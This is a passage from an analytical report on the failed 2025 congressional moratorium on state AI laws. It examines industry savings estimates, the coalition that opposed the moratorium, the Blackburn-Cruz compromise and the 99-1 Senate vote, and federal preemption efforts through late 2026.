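Neither joint letter estimated what the moratorium would be worth to the federal government. Wagener estimated this twice for CCIA, the second time in November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. His second estimate put the savings at about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. Wagener used a figure from CCIA's own research, a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, and assumed that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He also assumed that competition would make contractors pass all of the savings on to the government.

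The other $561 billion is added tax revenue. Wagener began with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He raised the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecasts by an amount that grows gradually to $659 billion in 2035. He assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of each year's added GDP as tax.

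Wagener credited the whole gain to preemption, but the forecast he used, Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), compares an economy with AI to one without it and does not estimate the effect of state laws. His total is therefore correct only if AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 while states remain free to regulate it. He argued only that adoption would probably "slow significantly". If preemption accounted for a fifth of AI's gain, the same method would produce about $112 billion in revenue.

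Even the full effect of AI may be smaller than CCIA's figure. Arnon estimated, in what he called a very preliminary analysis, that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, with or without preemption.

Wagener's first estimate, which CCIA published in May 2025, was less than half as large.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for AI users | 25% | 15% |
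| Extra adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Added GDP | $120 billion every year | Rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Added tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The difference comes mostly from how he counted growth. In May he assumed that AI would make the economy grow 0.4 percentage points faster each year, but he kept the gain at $120 billion a year. Faster growth accumulates, so the gain should have been about $240 billion in the second year and $1.2 trillion in the tenth. With that correction, his May assumptions would have produced about $1.1 trillion in revenue. His first estimate was therefore too low given his assumptions, though there too he credited all of AI's gain to preemption.

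There appears to be no independent estimate of the savings from preemption. Broadband Breakfast noted in November 2026 that the $600 billion depended on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. When S&P Global (2025) reported the estimate, the opponents it quoted defended state consumer protections and Congress's authority but did not challenge the number. Wagener gave plausible reasons why state laws might slow adoption, such as the time software companies would spend building different features for different states. The savings depend on the length of this delay, which he did not measure.

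## Who opposed the moratorium and how the Senate removed it

The moratorium's opponents also wrote to Congress. They were a more varied group than its supporters, ranging from Republican governors to the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labour unions. Cantwell noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium.

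| Date of letter (2025) | Signatories | Latest public text |
|---|---|---|
| May | 40 state attorneys general | House bill |
| 3 June | 260 state legislators | House bill |
| 12 June | More than 50 civil rights and civil society groups | First Senate draft |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors | "Temporary pause" |
| 27 June | More than 100 groups, most of them concerned with child safety | "Temporary pause" |
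| 30 June | More than 130 child-safety, consumer and other groups | Five-year version |
| 30 June | AFL-CIO | Five-year version |

### State officials

The attorneys general had a stake in the moratorium because it would have stopped them from enforcing state AI laws. Dozens of them were already suing Meta, for instance, over claims that it designed its platforms to addict teenagers.

The state legislators came from all 50 states. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They were a small fraction of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so their letter is stronger evidence of bipartisan opposition than of majority opposition. Their distinctive argument was about unforeseen problems. ChatGPT was less than three years old, and they did not want to spend the next ten years without the power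 to respond to new technology. On 26 June, associations of state and local governments also opposed the moratorium in a joint letter published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers.

The governors were probably the hardest opponents for Republican senators to ignore. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the group. They praised the budget bill, agreed that America had to stay ahead of China in AI, and asked Congress to remove only the moratorium. They argued that states had already passed sensible protections, and that Congress should not take away so much power through a budget bill without a proper public debate.

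Like CTA, the governors did not mention broadband money. They described the provision as a ban on any state regulation of AI, although by 27 June the Senate text bound only states that received certain grants and exempted laws that applied equally to other technology.

The 17 states were home to 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Majority Leader John Thune. For a Republican senator, a governor of the same party who supported the rest of the budget bill was harder to dismiss than the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposed all of it.

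Republican leaders also had few votes to spare. An amendment to remove the moratorium needed a simple majority, so four Republicans would be enough to pass one if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it. The Texas Tribune (2025) had named four ardent opponents: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

### Civil rights, child-safety and conservative groups

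The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organisations, was most concerned about discrimination, and its letter of 12 June gave facial recognition as an example. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require independent testing or accuracy standards for the technology. Six of the seven people it was known to have misidentified were Black. Seven cases are too few to measure an error rate, but they show why a state might want the software tested before the police rely on it.

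The coalition overstated its case on privacy, writing that the moratorium could "completely eliminate" consumer privacy laws. Cantwell's staff thought this unlikely and expected the moratorium to block only the parts of those laws that applied to AI.

Child-safety groups argued that AI was already harming children. Their letter of 27 June described AI companions that sent sexual content to children, and cited a finding that 15% of high-school students knew of a classmate victimized by AI-generated sexual imagery. Congress had just passed a law against such imagery, so the companions better illustrated a gap that only states were filling. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

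The signatories included the NAACP, a teachers' union and several conservative Christian groups. On Steve Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State*. Accounting Today's *Senate strikes AI provision from tax bill* reported that Trump never publicly endorsed the provision that summer, despite pressure from its supporters.

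### The Blackburn-Cruz text

Blackburn was the most prominent Republican critic of the moratorium, but she was open to a narrower one. Axios (2025) reported that in the last week of June she privately proposed to Cruz a shorter pause that would exempt certain state laws. She particularly wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes people liable for using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. Cruz said his text did not affect the act.

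On Sunday 29 June the two senators agreed on a new version. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and kept the condition on broadband money. Earlier drafts had exempted "generally applicable" laws, and the new text gave examples, including laws on

- unfair or deceptive practices;
- child online safety and child sexual abuse material; and
- the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

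But the exemption covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Bullock and Arnold concluded that this test would probably defeat the exemptions Blackburn had negotiated. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design. The clause could therefore fail to protect such a law even while naming it as an example.

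The burden test could also be read as limiting only the last item on the list, common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Bullock and Arnold thought this reading less likely because common law is general and seldom burdens AI more than anything else, so a test for common law alone would have had little purpose. They also relied on the position of a comma, though Cantwell's office quoted the clause without it. Under either reading, Tennessee might have had to defend its law in court before it could enforce it.

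Supporters thought critics were describing a loophole that did not exist. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption. It expected states to stretch that exemption to regulate AI under another name. That was a reasonable concern, but the institute did not explain what purpose the burden test served if it did not limit the exemption.

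Some of Cantwell's warnings overstated what the amendment would override. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, her staff argued that the deal would override state laws on robocalls, including an Arkansas law from 1981. Such laws treat automatic diallers differently from people who dial by hand. But to count as an automated decision system under the amendment, a machine had to issue something like a score or recommendation, and one that works through a list of numbers and plays a recording does not. Her staff's stronger example was a Maine law, enacted on 12 June, against using chatbots to mislead customers into thinking they are dealing with a person.

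Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, told senators that the deal was in one way worse than the ten-year version, because it subjected even common law to the burden test. A company facing a negligence or fraud claim could argue that the claim placed an undue burden on its AI. This argument has some force because a judge might consider a very large award undue, even though a negligence rule that applies to everyone is hardly disproportionate.

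The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that litigation over the test could create a different kind of patchwork, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. If courts disagreed about which laws were too burdensome, companies would still face different rules in different states.

The coalition of more than 130 groups argued that the broadband condition would also leave a patchwork of state laws. States that wanted to keep their AI laws could turn down their share of $500 million, so the pause would bind only the states that took the money. This was a serious problem for the business groups' case, since a moratorium that states could decline would not give companies uniform rules. CTA and the chambers of commerce had not addressed the problem in their letters, which left out the condition.

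TechNet, an association that represents technology executives, applauded the deal as an agreement to pause "state AI model development legislation". Its statement is undated, but Andrews quoted it in her report on the Senate vote, so it dates from around 30 June 2025. TechNet's description was too narrow, because the text covered AI systems and automated decision systems as well as models. It could therefore affect a law on landlords' screening software as well as one on companies that develop large models.

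### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

The deal lasted less than a day. On Monday 30 June, Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*). Venzke (2025) told senators that the ACLU would score their votes on it. Bannon and Davis attacked the burden test on Bannon's show, calling it a loophole for technology companies.

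That night Blackburn backed out. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies keep exploiting children and creators, MeriTalk reported. She then joined Cantwell in offering the same amendment to remove the moratorium. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists Blackburn as the senator who proposed it. A Republican sponsor presumably made the amendment easier for other Republicans to support. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also backed it, according to Inside Privacy.

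The Senate reached the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during a "vote-a-rama", the long session near the end of a budget debate in which senators vote on one amendment after another. Cruz told the chamber that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He blamed China, California's Democratic governor and a teachers' union leader, among others. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican state officials who had opposed the moratorium.

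Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The amendment passed 99–1, and Cruz voted for it.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He does not appear to have given a reason. He opposed the whole budget bill and had announced two days earlier that he would retire from the Senate. One commentator wrote soon afterwards that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, in which case his vote was not an endorsement of the moratorium.

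The Senate passed the budget bill later that day by 51 votes to 50. The House approved the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day. Michael Petricone of CTA told Axios (2025) that the "failure" left startups facing "a chaotic patchwork of state laws".

### How many senators rejected preemption?

Many of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium had not rejected preemption in principle. Once the compromise was gone, they were deciding whether to keep a ten-year moratorium tied to broadband grants. A senator could oppose that text and still want a shorter pause or a federal law that replaced state rules.

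Several senators who voted to remove the moratorium wanted some form of preemption. Cruz had written the provision, and Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) described Mike Rounds of South Dakota as a proponent. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had said the week before that "we've got to have uniformity" but was waiting for Cruz and Blackburn to settle their dispute, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Even Blackburn supported preemption on some subjects. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025), she defended state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" and listed her own bills on children's safety, digital replicas and privacy as examples.

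Cruz had stopped fighting for the provision, which also encouraged a lopsided result. Republicans who still liked it could not save it, and voting to keep it would only have given opponents something to use against them.

A vote on the Blackburn-Cruz deal would probably have been much closer. If Blackburn had supported it and every Democrat had opposed it, the other three Republicans on the Tribune's list would have brought the opposition to 50, a tie that the vice-president could break. Collins would have made it 51. All four might not have voted against a five-year version, but the count casts doubt on Cruz's claim that the deal "would have passed easily". So does a recollection in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that everyone had come to realise "the votes weren't there".

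The broadband condition probably also lost the moratorium some support. Cruz had added it to satisfy the Byrd Rule, but it gave senators who cared little about AI regulation a reason to worry about internet access in their states. Axios judged that the tactic had backfired.

### Federal attempts since the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill, now with Trump's public endorsement. Markey and Warren (2025) urged their fellow Democrats to oppose any defence bill that contained a moratorium, telling them they had "direct control" over the outcome. A defence bill usually needs 60 votes, so Republicans could not pass it alone. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys general also wrote to Congress on 25 November to oppose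 a moratorium. Congress passed the defence bill without one.

On 11 December 2025, while the defence bill was still before the Senate, Trump also acted on his own by signing Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. This revived the condition on broadband money in a new form, without a vote in Congress. TechNet called the order "an important step".

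Only Congress could pass the national law that the associations wanted. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for one, and TechNet said that lawmakers increasingly saw the need for federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which TechNet hoped would advance the debate on national rules and help avoid a patchwork of state laws.

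By November 2026 the FRONTIER Act, the House's main AI bill, was moving away from what the associations had sought, because its revised text included only floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. In early December the bill had still not passed, and Congress had not enacted any law that generally preempted state AI laws.
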